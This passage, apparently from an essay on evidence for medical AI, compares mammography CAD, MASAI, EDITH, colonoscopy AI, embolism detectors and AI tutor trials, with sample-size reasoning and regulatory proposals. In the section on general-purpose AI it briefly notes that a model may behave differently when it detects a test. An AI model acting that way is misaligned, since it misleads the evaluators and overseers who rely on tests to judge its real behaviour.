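American clinics also widely use tomosynthesis, or 3D mammography, in which the radiologist scrolls through thin slices of the breast. MASAI used 2D images from one manufacturer's machines. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, *ESR Essentials*, note that few studies have tested AI on 3D images. Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations. If AI had read every scan first and only the high-risk ones had gone to a radiologist, human reading would have fallen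 by about 70% and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers it had found. But much like the early estimates for CAD, these figures were calculated from old scans, and the AI did not affect any radiologist's decisions.

Joann Elmore, who has studied CAD since its early years, wrote in a comment on an article by the cardiologist Eric Topol that radiologists usually see the AI's report before they look at the examination, which can change how they look at it. In MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's score first but its marks last. A clinic that buys the same software and shows everything at the start is using a procedure that the trial didn't test. The Swedish readers were also experienced, and 11 of the 16 read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

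#### What American users report

Azadeh Elmi's team at the University of California, San Diego, conducted the survey of breast radiologists described earlier and published it in *Clinical Imaging* in August 2026. In that survey, 35% of users reported seeing fewer recalls, while 59% of non-users expected them. Similarly, 29% of users reported relief from burnout, while 56% of non-users expected it, according to AuntMinnie. The survey asked about recalls in general and recorded impressions rather than counts, so it does not show that the software failed to reduce false recalls, as some people have concluded.

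The non-users also hoped for more than the best trial, MASAI in Sweden, justified. In that trial, AI increased the number of cancers found and reduced the number of readings, but recalls rose slightly. A radiologist who bought AI to reduce recalls might therefore be disappointed even if it performed as it did in MASAI.

All 215 respondents to the survey belonged to the Society of Breast Imaging, so the finding that 47% of them used AI does not show that half of American radiologists do. Specialists interested in AI may also be more likely both to buy it and to answer questions about it. Another survey of the society's members, reported in *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026), had a response rate of only 7.2%.

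### Trials now under way

PRISM, a trial Elmore co-leads, is designed to test whether AI helps radiologists read mammograms in the United States. It randomly assigns mammograms at several medical centres to a radiologist working alone or with Transpara. Before the trial began, 118 of 119 participating radiologists answered a survey. Of those, 94% thought newer AI tools were helpful, and 60% thought the same of traditional CAD, a decade after Lehman's study.

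The British trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), is much larger. Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that it began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 with £10 million of public money and should eventually involve nearly 700,000 women at about 30 sites. One of its leaders is Fiona Gilbert, who also led the British trial of CAD.

According to its entry in a trial registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), EDITH will randomly assign whole clinic days to one of three procedures:

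- two human readers, as now
- one human reader, followed by AI in place of the second
- AI first, which sends low-risk mammograms to one reader and high-risk ones to two

In the third procedure, a mammogram with a very high score always goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a panel decides. The researchers will look for at least one more cancer detected per 1,000 women and will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. Those limits are strict by CAD's standards. If AI only just met both, it would lead to two more recalls for each additional cancer detected.

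EDITH should also show whether the benefit depends on the brand of AI, which MASAI did not. The organisers will randomly allocate one approved AI product to each site and, towards the end, run the participating products on the same mammograms. They also plan to develop a method for monitoring AI once the whole country uses it. The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, and the follow-up on those will take more than three years.

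Even if EDITH clearly succeeded, American clinics would still have some of the same doubts, because two readers check each mammogram in its comparison group. Other randomised trials are running in Norway and Australia, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

### Colonoscopy: good trials and mixed results in use

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, which are polyps that might become cancer. AI software analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of success is the **adenoma detection rate**, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

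Unlike CAD, AI software for colonoscopy had strong evidence from real patients early on. A 2024 analysis in *Annals of Internal Medicine* pooled 44 randomised trials with about 36,000 patients in total. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. In COLO-DETECT, a British trial published the same year, the rates in ordinary National Health Service hospitals were 56.6% with AI and 48.4% without it.

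Several studies of AI-assisted colonoscopy in routine use found no clear improvement in the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find at least one precancerous polyp. At an Israeli hospital, the rate fell from 35% to about 30% after doctors started using AI. A study at Stanford University found no improvement either. A review that pooled eight non-randomised studies, with 9,782 patients, found a rate of 44% with AI and 38% without. The pooled ratio was 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.28, so the difference was not statistically significant.

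That interval includes both no effect and the ratio of about 1.2 from the randomised trials, so the studies of routine use don't refute the trials. They show that results vary widely between hospitals, and that a hospital can install the software and get no benefit.

There are plausible reasons for colonoscopy AI to have a smaller effect outside trials. Doctors in a trial can see whether the AI is on, and those who agree to take part may be keener than most to make it work. The software also depends on the doctor's technique because it can flag only what the camera shows. It can't help with areas the doctor misses by withdrawing the camera too quickly or not looking behind the folds of the bowel. In mammography, by contrast, the whole image is available before anyone reads it.

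Guideline panels looked at much the same evidence in 2025 and disagreed. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation for the software, a panel convened by the *BMJ* made a weak recommendation against routine use, and the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against it. Most of the additional adenomas the software finds are small. A modelling study estimated that it would prevent about 11 bowel cancers and two deaths per 10,000 people over ten years, while sending several hundred more people for repeat colonoscopies. The panels differed mainly over whether the benefit justifies the extra colonoscopies, which depends on which outcome is used to judge it.

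#### Do doctors lose skill?

In August 2025, a team led by Krzysztof Budzyń published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The study included only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, when they used AI for only some patients, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies done without it. The difference was six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

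If AI caused the drop, it did so quickly, and in doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń's team suggested that doctors may become less attentive when they get used to having help. Taplin's radiologists had shown a related effect with CAD, but they overlooked unmarked cancers while the software was running, whereas the Polish doctors did worse when their AI was switched off.

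However, other explanations for the study's results, such as workload, are hard to dismiss. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors were probably busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is lower than their unaided rate a few months before. Loss of skill alone wouldn't explain that. Perhaps the patients were different, or the doctors were more rushed.

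If working with AI makes clinicians worse without it, a trial in which the same clinicians work both with and without it will exaggerate the benefit, because the unaided group gets worse care than it would have had before. MASAI's radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. The detection rate without AI was 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,000 women and works out at about 4.6 among the rest. Chance could easily produce a drop of that size, but the PRISM and EDITH trials should be large enough to check for a real one.

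### Software that detects blood clots in the lung

Most AI devices have no randomised trial or comparison in routine use, so the most anyone can do is check the software's accuracy in the field against the figures from clearance. Mansuri and colleagues did this for two of Aidoc's products at the 17 facilities of Emory University's health system in Georgia. Both products detect pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. One is for scans ordered because doctors suspected a clot, and the other is for scans done for other reasons.

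| | In the clearance test | In use, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected clots: sensitivity | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| Suspected clots: specificity | 94.0% | 99.1% |
| Unsuspected clots: sensitivity | 89.7% | 73.5% |
| Unsuspected clots: specificity | 90.1% | 99.8% |

(The paper also gives 90.1% for the first product's specificity at clearance, possibly by confusion with the second.)

The software's sensitivity was eight points lower in the hospital than in the test, but its specificity was higher, as would happen if the maker had set a stricter threshold. On the bell-curve model used earlier for radiologists, tightening the cleared product's threshold until its specificity reached 99.1% would lower its sensitivity to about 80%. Its sensitivity in the hospital was higher than that, at 86.8%, so these figures are not evidence that the software got worse at telling clots from healthy arteries.

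The two tests also don't show that the AI got better, because they differed in other ways. The clearance test used 499 selected scans, while the hospital study used 30,678. Mansuri and colleagues took the correct answers from the radiologists' reports, and the radiologists had seen the AI's result before writing them. If both the AI and the radiologist missed a clot, the researchers counted the patient as not having one. They also left out nearly a quarter of the scans for suspected clots because the image was poor or the report was inconclusive, and those are presumably the hard ones. They couldn't confirm that the hospital ran the version the FDA had cleared, and they call the comparison illustrative.

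The breakdown by type of clot is more useful to a hospital than the overall figures. The software caught 99.3% of the large clots that straddle the main artery, but only 72.9% of those in the smallest branches. A clearance test with many large clots would therefore give a high sensitivity that doesn't apply to small clots, even with no fault in the software or the test. The clots the software misses also tend to be the ones that people miss, so it may help less than its overall sensitivity suggests.

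Unsuspected clots could be the exception. A radiologist checking a scan for cancer spread isn't looking for clots, so software that always checks for them might help even at 73.5%. Mansuri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists' sensitivity for these clots rose from 80.0% to 96.2% with AI. Their own data can't test this because the software ran on every eligible scan, leaving no comparison group. Emory now knows much more about the accuracy of its software than American clinics knew about CAD, but these data don't show whether patients get treatment sooner or survive more often.

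### When the early promise has held

European breast screening is the clearest success so far for newer medical AI. Researchers tested it differently from how companies had tested CAD, by measuring what radiologists decided about ordinary patients, including patients with cancer whom they failed to recall. The gains in routine screening in Germany and Denmark were somewhat smaller than in the Swedish trial but clearly similar in kind.

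The colonoscopy trials also measured doctors' decisions about real patients, but their results have carried over to routine practice less reliably. One likely reason is that the benefit depends heavily on the setting. A Swedish screening programme fixes in advance who reads each mammogram and when the marks appear, and two radiologists can decide a doubtful case together. A doctor doing a colonoscopy decides alone, within seconds, whether to look more closely at a box on the screen, and some doctors will do so more often than others.

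A hospital is therefore more likely to get the Swedish results if it copies the Swedish procedure as well as the software. American clinics can copy only part of that procedure unless they hire second readers, and the PRISM trial should show how much that part helps.

The FDA cleared CAD, Transpara, the clot detectors and the best-known polyp detector, and three of the four use deep learning, so a buyer could not have used either fact to predict which of them would work well in practice. A comparison of clinicians with and without the product, on ordinary patients in a clinic like the buyer's, would have been a much better guide, but for most of the 1,357 devices no one has published one.

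## Which outcome evidence should count, and how much of it is needed

In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers over the next two years. A hospital could call this a clear success or an open question, depending on which number it uses. Asking for "real-world evidence" doesn't settle which one to use, because both numbers come from ordinary patients.

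### From marks on a film to deaths avoided

The table lists six ways to measure a screening aid, starting with the quickest.

| Measure | What an improvement shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on known cancers | The software recognises cancer | Radiologists may dismiss the marks |
| Readers' accuracy in a test | Radiologists decide better on the test images | They may read differently in a clinic |
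| Cancers found at screening | More women get a diagnosis | Some of the disease may be harmless |
| Interval cancers | Screening misses fewer cancers that soon cause symptoms | The numbers are small and depend on the gap between screens |
| Advanced cancers | Doctors catch dangerous cancers earlier | It takes several years and more than one screen |
| Deaths from breast cancer | Fewer women die of the disease | The software and the treatments will have changed by then |

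CAD won approval mainly on the first measure. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, no trial of AI in mammography had reported results on the last measure by 2025.

Interval cancers are a good compromise. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* explains that they are usually more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Software can't reduce their number by finding harmless disease, because such disease would rarely have caused symptoms. But reported rates in two-yearly screening range from 0.8 to 3.0 per 1,000 women, so a programme needs its own comparison group rather than a published average. Counting advanced cancers has the same advantage, and it also includes those that doctors find at the next screen.

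None of these measures includes the harms. False recalls are easy to count within weeks, but overdiagnosis takes years to estimate because researchers have to see whether the excess of cancers in the group screened with the software lasts over several screening rounds.

A product's effect on radiologists' time can count for or against it. Lehman and colleagues suggested that CAD might still be useful if it reduced the time radiologists spend searching for faint calcium deposits. A hospital could reasonably buy software that halves reading time and leaves patients no worse off, but its maker should have to show that patients are no worse off.

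Radiology has had a general version of this ladder since 1991, when Fryback and Thornbury published *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991). They proposed six levels:

1. The images are technically good.
2. Readers interpret them accurately.
3. The information changes what the doctor thinks.
4. It changes how the doctor manages the patient.
5. The patient does better.
6. The benefits to society justify the costs.

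In their view, success at each level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the levels above it. CAD often failed at the third level. The software marked many cancers that clinics had missed, but in Nishikawa's experiment radiologists ignored 71% of those correct marks.

*Radiology in the era of value-based healthcare*, a joint statement by several radiology societies, notes that people generally think a scan adds value for patients only from level 4 upwards, but much of the research stays at levels 1 and 2. *Beyond Accuracy*, a paper on tests for infections, says the data that companies submit to the FDA on laboratory tests also tend to stop there. It adds that Medicare uses the six levels, among other frameworks, when deciding what to pay for. Congress had already made that decision for CAD.

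### More cancers found, with no one better off

DCIS shows why the number of cancers found isn't enough evidence, even though it comes from real patients and is available within months. The table compares two invented tools that each find eight more cancers per 10,000 women, a gain of about 20%. The starting figures are close to those in Lehman's data for examinations without CAD.

| Per 10,000 women | No software | Tool A | Tool B |
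|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 41 | 49 | 49 |
| Of these, invasive | 31 | 31 | 39 |
| Of these, DCIS | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Interval cancers in the next year | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Both companies could advertise the same gain. Tool B finds invasive cancers earlier, including two that would have caused symptoms within a year. Tool A helps only the women whose DCIS would have become dangerous, and the others undergo treatment they didn't need. CAD's record looks more like Tool A's, since Lehman and colleagues found that more DCIS and slightly fewer invasive cancers were detected with CAD.

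First10EM's *Evidence for Diagnostic Tests*, a physician's summary, cautions that a more sensitive test may detect a different range of disease, so doctors can't assume that treatment will help the additional patients as much as it helped the earlier ones.

Nobody knows exactly how much DCIS is harmless, because doctors treat it when they find it. *Cost-Effectiveness and Harm-Benefit Analyses of Risk-Based Screening Strategies for Breast Cancer* cites estimates that between 14% and 53% of cases would become invasive over ten years or more. Lehman's data show about 24 more cases of DCIS per 100,000 examinations with CAD than without it. If CAD caused that difference, about 3 to 13 of those 24 women would have developed invasive cancer in that time without treatment, and the other 11 to 21 would not.

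Evidence also suggests that finding DCIS helps. *Screen detection of ductal carcinoma in situ* compared 84 screening units in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, with data on 5.2 million women. Units that found more DCIS had fewer invasive interval cancers over the next three years, about one fewer for every three cases of DCIS. The researchers adjusted for the small and the high-grade invasive cancers each unit found, but the units may have differed in other ways. If the one-in-three rate held, CAD's 24 additional cases would prevent about eight interval cancers per 100,000 examinations, far too few for any study of CAD to detect.

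A trial should therefore report invasive cancers and DCIS separately, with the grade of each, as MASAI did. Readers who disagree about the value of finding DCIS can then draw their own conclusions.

### What each study design protects against

Study design matters as much as the choice of outcome. Supporters and critics of computer-aided detection (CAD) argued for years over results that differed partly because researchers had made different comparisons.

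| Design | Error it prevents | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison in the same clinics | Mistaking lasting differences between clinics for an effect | Other changes over the same period, such as new X-ray equipment |
| Registry cohort, comparing records with and without the software | Overlooking cancers that other hospitals diagnose later | Clinics and women with the software may differ in ways nobody recorded |
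| Paired reading of the same mammograms | Mistaking differences between women for an effect | One reading may influence the other |
| Random assignment of individual women | Systematic differences between the groups, recorded or not | Radiologists who read for both groups may carry habits from one to the other |
| Random assignment of whole clinics (a cluster trial) | Habits carrying over within a clinic | With few clinics, the groups may differ by chance |
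| Random order of adoption (a stepped-wedge trial) | Keener or better clinics adopting first | Analysts may misjudge how results were changing anyway |

Researchers also can't use paired reading to compare how women fare after each reading, because every woman receives a single course of care that depends on both. They can compare the readings on cancers found and recalls, but not on interval cancers or deaths.

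In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts without the software and adopts it at a randomly chosen time. For example, twelve clinics might draw lots, with two switching every three months. Researchers can compare each clinic with its own past and with the clinics still waiting. The design suits a product that a health service has already decided to introduce. It is less suited to screening, because an 18-month trial would mostly measure the temporary rise in detection that Nishikawa's model predicts.

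In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright point out that random assignment balances the groups only on average over many hypothetical repetitions, so the groups in a single trial may still differ by chance. They reject the idea that trials deserve a special status above other methods, but they also say that trials are valuable when your opponents don't share your prior beliefs, as in the dispute over CAD. Both sides could explain away an observational result by pointing to differences between clinics, and a randomised trial would have removed that argument.

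### How many women a study needs

Screening finds cancer in only about 4 of every 1,000 women, so even a large improvement involves few cases. For a trial with two equal groups, the usual approximation for the number of women in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the software and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

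If the software raises detection from 4.1 to 4.9 per 1,000, the first term is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.00896 and the squared difference is 0.00000064, which gives about 110,000 women per group. A rise to 4.5 requires about 420,000 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

| Change to detect | Rate without and with the software | Women per group |
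|---|---|---|
| Recalls rise by one percentage point | 9.1%, 10.1% | 14,000 |
| Cancers found rise by about 20% | 4.1, 4.9 per 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Cancers found rise by about 10% | 4.1, 4.5 per 1,000 | 420,000 |
| Interval cancers fall by 20% | 1.76, 1.41 per 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Interval cancers fall by 12%, as in MASAI | 1.76, 1.55 per 1,000 | 590,000 |
| Deaths over ten years fall by 5% | 4.0, 3.8 per 1,000 | 1.5 million |

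The death rate is assumed for illustration, but any plausible rate would require a very large trial. MASAI had about 53,000 women per group, which was enough to detect the 29% rise in cancers found. It would have needed to be about 11 times larger to have a good chance of confirming a 12% fall in interval cancers.

Paired reading needs far fewer women, because only the cancers on which the two readings disagree affect the comparison. If CAD can add findings but never remove them, about 10,000 women are enough to detect a rise from 4.1 to 4.9 cancers per 1,000 women, since eight extra cancers and no losses would be unlikely by chance. This is how Freer and Ulissey could report a gain after screening only 12,860 women. If CAD also caused some cancers to be missed, for example 0.5 per 1,000 women while adding 1.3, the study would need about 22,000 women.

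A cluster trial needs more women than an individually randomised trial, because women at the same clinic share its radiologists and equipment. Researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of women per clinic and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinics. If clinics' true detection rates typically differ from the average by 0.6 per 1,000, ρ is only about 0.00009, but with 10,000 women per clinic the multiplier is still 1.9. The trial would need about 21 clinics in each group to detect a 20% gain.

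Very few clinics could therefore learn from their own data whether such a tool helps. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year and randomly uses the software for half of them would need 22 years to detect a 20% increase in cancers found, and 84 years to detect a 10% increase. (The earlier estimate of five years for a 20% increase assumed that the clinic knew its previous rate exactly and that nothing else had changed.) American facilities average fewer than 4,000 screening mammograms a year, so most would need much longer.

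The United States performs 220,000 screening mammograms in about three days, so there are plenty of women to study, but someone has to organise the comparison.

### What a good result covers

A trial measures benefit relative to a comparator, which is why the British trial of CAD left the American question open. The comparator can also improve. In his 2015 editorial, Fenton suggested that digital mammography may have helped radiologists so much that any effect of CAD became undetectable, according to Imaging Technology News (2015). If he was right, CAD could have helped radiologists who read film but not those who read digital images. As AI spreads, new products will have to improve on care that already uses older AI, so the gains are likely to be smaller and the trials larger.

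A result is also specific to one version of the software, and accuracy varies considerably between settings as well as products. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools studies of AI reading without a radiologist and gives an average area under the ROC curve of 0.89. But the prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would probably fall, is 0.73 to 0.96. Neither the date of the study nor its design explained the variation. Kennedy describes a 2022 case in which a set of deep-learning models that had done well in earlier tests did worse on a more diverse group of American patients.

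Even with the same software, a sound trial may not predict what happens elsewhere. Deaton and Cartwright explain this with what they call support factors, the conditions that a cause needs in order to work. Leaving a television on can burn down a house, but only if there is something like faulty wiring. In simplified form, their model is:

outcome = θ(w) × T + other causes

A treatment's effect on a person depends on that person's support factors, which are the other conditions that influence how well it works. A trial estimates the average effect among its own participants, so the average can be different in a population with different support factors, even if the trial was perfect.

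Suppose AI helps find 1.5 more cancers per 1,000 women at clinics where radiologists look carefully at every high score, and 0.2 more at clinics where they don't. A trial in which 90% of women attend the first kind of clinic would show a gain of about 1.4 per 1,000. In a country where only 30% do, the gain would be about 0.6. Both figures are correct, but anyone who relies on the trial's average alone would expect more than twice the gain that country gets.

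Deaton and Cartwright give an example from economics. Many countries pay poor families to send their children to school. Across 29 estimates, the effect on attendance ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. The payments mostly work, but only where families want the money and there is a functioning school nearby.

They recommend working out why a treatment worked and checking whether the same conditions hold in the new place. An American hospital can do this for MASAI without running its own trial, by checking how many of the Swedish conditions it shares, such as a second reader for the riskiest mammograms and a low recall rate.

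### Proposals for stricter evidence

Fenton makes the simplest proposal, which is to hold back broad investment until the large studies are finished. Diana Miglioretti, who was senior author on Lehman's study, also told Imaging Technology News that stronger evidence should come before payment. Taken literally, the proposal is circular, because researchers can't study a product in ordinary practice unless some clinics use it and someone pays for it. It makes more sense as a limit on how widely insurers pay before the results are available.

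Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee offered a way around this problem in 2022, when they drew four lessons from CAD. AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?* sets them out:

- Radiologists may defer to software, especially if they see its output first, so researchers should test different ways of showing it in routine work.
- Payment should depend on better outcomes for patients, such as finding more invasive cancers with a poor prognosis and having fewer interval cancers.
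- The FDA should keep evaluating products after clearance, for example on collections of images that stay up to date.
- Lawmakers should clarify who is liable when a doctor using AI misses a cancer.

For the second lesson, they recommended **coverage with evidence development**, in which an insurer pays for a product while researchers collect data on it, and periodically reviews the results. From 2006, Medicare paid for PET scans for many cancers on condition that doctors reported their plans for the patient to a registry before and after the scan. The doctors changed their plans in more than a third of cases, and Medicare widened its coverage in 2009. This was evidence at Fryback and Thornbury's fourth level, and it didn't show that patients lived longer. A similar scheme for CAD could have recorded every mark that changed a radiologist's mind without showing whether women benefited. The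 insurer therefore has to specify the outcome and the comparison group before it starts paying.

A regulator could also make clearance expire unless the company shows a benefit in practice, which would give companies a reason to finish their studies. The European regulation, as passed in 2017, already limits device certificates to five years, but companies can renew them without comparing patients treated with and without the device. The deadline would have to leave enough time to finish the studies. MASAI took almost five years to get from its first enrolment to its interval cancer results, so under a three-year limit the software's clearance would have expired before its best evidence appeared.

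The most specific proposal is Lunde's, in the 2026 review of 1,357 devices. It has three phases:

1. Before clearance, the company tests the device on varied existing data and reports results by demographic group.
2. Around the time of clearance, it studies at least 500 patients in real clinical work, looking at safety and usability.
3. After clearance, it runs a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients, using outcomes that matter to them.

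The second phase is a reasonable test of whether staff can use the device and whether anything goes obviously wrong. But 500 screened women would include only about two cancers found by screening, which is far too few to tell whether more cancers are being found. The review's justification for the threshold is that nearly three-quarters of current trials fall below it, which doesn't show that 500 is enough.

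The third phase has the same problem in breast screening. With 1,000 women in each group, cancer detection would have to rise from about 4 per 1,000 to about 17 for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is impossible because only about 6 women in 1,000 have cancer. A trial of 2,000 can be large enough for very ill hospital patients, since about 900 per group would be enough to detect a fall in deaths from 20% to 15%. A single minimum size would let screening trials that are far too small count as proof, so regulators should set the size of each trial based on how common the outcome is and the smallest benefit worth having.

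### The case against waiting

Delay causes avoidable deaths if the tool works. American radiologists came to use computer-aided detection (CAD) on about 26 million screening mammograms a year. Suppose a better product found 10% more cancers at that volume, or about 10,000 a year, and that one in 20 of those women would otherwise have died. Waiting six years for definitive results would then mean about 3,000 avoidable deaths. The one-in-20 figure is invented, but the case for early adoption doesn't depend on its exact value. A regulator is more likely to be blamed for approving a useless product than for delaying a useful one, since nobody can identify the women who died because of the delay.

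Another serious objection, which supporters of stricter evidence accept, is that an algorithm may be out of date by the time researchers finish testing it. Lee acknowledges this about five-year tests in UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI’s benefit*, and Lunde's review makes much the same point.

Many devices also don't merit a trial. It would be unreasonable to require a count of deaths for software that measures a heart chamber slightly faster. If each of the 1,357 devices needed 220,000 participants, the trials would involve about 300 million people, close to the population of the United States. Small companies would struggle to pay for even one such trial, so requiring one for every device could leave the market to a few large firms.

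The objection about low-risk tools is right, so the evidence required should match the claim. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose that an institution relying on an AI system should state its exact claim, the evidence for it, and the people and setting that the evidence covers. If the evidence falls short, regulators can narrow the permitted use without banning the product. They also distinguish evidence that a prediction is accurate from evidence that acting on it improves outcomes. Under this approach, a company could sell measuring software based on a test of its accuracy, but to claim that the product saves lives or catches dangerous cancers sooner, it would need evidence for that claim.

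Obsolescence is a good reason to design trials differently. Researchers can assign clinics to use whichever version is current, so that the result applies to a policy of using the product and keeping it updated. They can also save the trial's mammograms and run each new version on them. If a new version flags the same cancers with no more false alarms, researchers can reasonably assume that most of the benefit carries over, at least if radiologists are shown the output in the same way. If the new version is too different for the old trial to apply, its maker can't cite that trial as evidence for it.

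Delay may lead to avoidable deaths, but moving quickly can also cause harm. If the product doesn't help, and specificity falls by half a percentage point, as it did in Fenton's second study, 26 million examinations a year would lead to about 130,000 additional recalls of healthy women. So the case for moving quickly depends on how likely the product is to work.

Health services can also avoid much of the delay by choosing at random which clinics get the software first. They can't install it everywhere on the same day, so a random order gives them a fair comparison without keeping the product from anyone who would otherwise have had it. Britain's EDITH trial does something similar by randomly choosing the reading procedure for each clinic day.

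Medicare could have done this with CAD. In 2004, three years after the extra payments began, radiologists used CAD for 39% of Medicare screening examinations. If the total number of examinations was about the same as in 2008, more than two million were done with CAD that year and more than three million without it. If Medicare had chosen by lottery which clinics could claim the extra payments first, and linked the results to cancer registries, it could probably have learned within a few years whether CAD raised detection by even 10%. About as many women would have had CAD in the meantime as actually did.

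## Whether the CAD record tells us anything about general-purpose AI

It isn't obvious that we can learn anything about general-purpose AI from mammography CAD, a tool from the 1990s built for one task. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions on almost any subject, and agents built on the same models carry out long tasks such as writing software. Developers also release new versions every few months, whereas the study that showed most clearly how little CAD added came 17 years after its approval.

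The argument that the CAD record applies to general-purpose AI is that people come to trust both in similar ways, so wide adoption is weak evidence of safety for both. Developers test a model on fixed sets of questions before release, much as R2 tested CAD on old films, and they can tune the next version on the questions the last one got wrong. The products then spread quickly. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release in late 2022, whereas CAD took ten years to reach three-quarters of Medicare screens. Users also rarely see what would have happened without the product. A student who solves a problem with a chatbot doesn't find out how much she would have learned by solving it alone.

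There are also strong reasons to doubt that the CAD record applies to general-purpose AI. The FDA judges a device for its intended use, but a chatbot has thousands of uses, so there is no single figure like sensitivity to measure. A study may describe a model that its developer has already retired. CAD marked a film the same way wherever it ran, but a general-purpose model may behave differently when it detects a test. Users can also check some of an AI system's work without a controlled study, such as by having a computer verify its proof of a theorem.

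Education is a good place to compare the two arguments, because a student's failure to learn a lesson, like a missed cancer, is hard to notice at the time, and researchers have run several randomised trials of AI tutors.

### AI tutors in real classrooms

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons. The feature mostly responds to students with questions instead of answers. After eight weeks of use, students in those classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). A gain of that size would move a median student to about the 60th percentile.

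Teachers ran much of each lesson. They set its aims, put students in pairs at a shared device, led a discussion afterwards and summed up. Teachers in the comparison classes received the same training, so training alone doesn't explain the gain. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used the product.

Stronger students gained more. The effect was about 0.2 larger for each standard deviation a student started above the average. If that relationship is linear, students who started about 1.3 standard deviations below the average gained nothing.

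Two American trials had less encouraging results. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online practice site, with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and their small gains were similar to those from the site without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses at a university, across 30 instructors. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, a loss larger than the gain in Sierra Leone.

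These trials differ in the students' ages, the subjects and the software, so they can't show which difference mattered. A trial in Turkish high schools is more useful because it compared two ways of deploying the same model. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some students an ordinary chat interface and others a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it. They didn't think they had learned less. The version with hints raised practice scores by even more and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

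A school that looked only at practice scores would have kept either version. Practice scores, like the number of cancers found at screening, can rise without anyone being better off.

Hamsa Bastani also took part in a much larger trial with a better result. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors built whatever AI tools they thought would suit their classes, such as tutors, exam practice and role-playing exercises. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start at once or one term later, and measured learning mostly with supervised paper exams. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations with each class weighted equally and by 0.32 with each student weighted equally.

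Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the instructors' knowledge of their own students, in contrast to earlier trials in which everyone had to use the same tool. That is plausible, but their trial had no group with a standard tool, so it couldn't test the explanation. The instructors were also taking part in a study of AI, and may have been more enthusiastic than their colleagues.

Course evaluations in the same trial didn't improve. The estimated effect was −0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. A university that relied on those evaluations would have seen no reason to keep tools that had helped its students. But when the researchers asked students directly about the AI, 16 times as many said it had improved their experience as said it had made it worse. About 40% of the students answered that survey, and they may have been the more enthusiastic ones.

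Good results in a controlled study may also not carry over to a school. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Students learned as much from the AI tutors as from the human ones, even though the researchers gave the AI little guidance on how to teach. In Tennessee, many students hardly opened the tutor, so it could do little to help them.

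These studies weaken the objection that general-purpose AI has too many uses and changes too fast for outcome research. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model two-thirds of the way through the study, and students used the newer one. *StudentBench* added new models as they became available. The trial in 19 universities covered dozens of tools. It tested the policy of letting instructors design their own AI, and that policy can outlast any one model. However, the trial was too small to show which tools worked, so an instructor who copied just one would be guessing that it worked.

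### Programmers who felt faster

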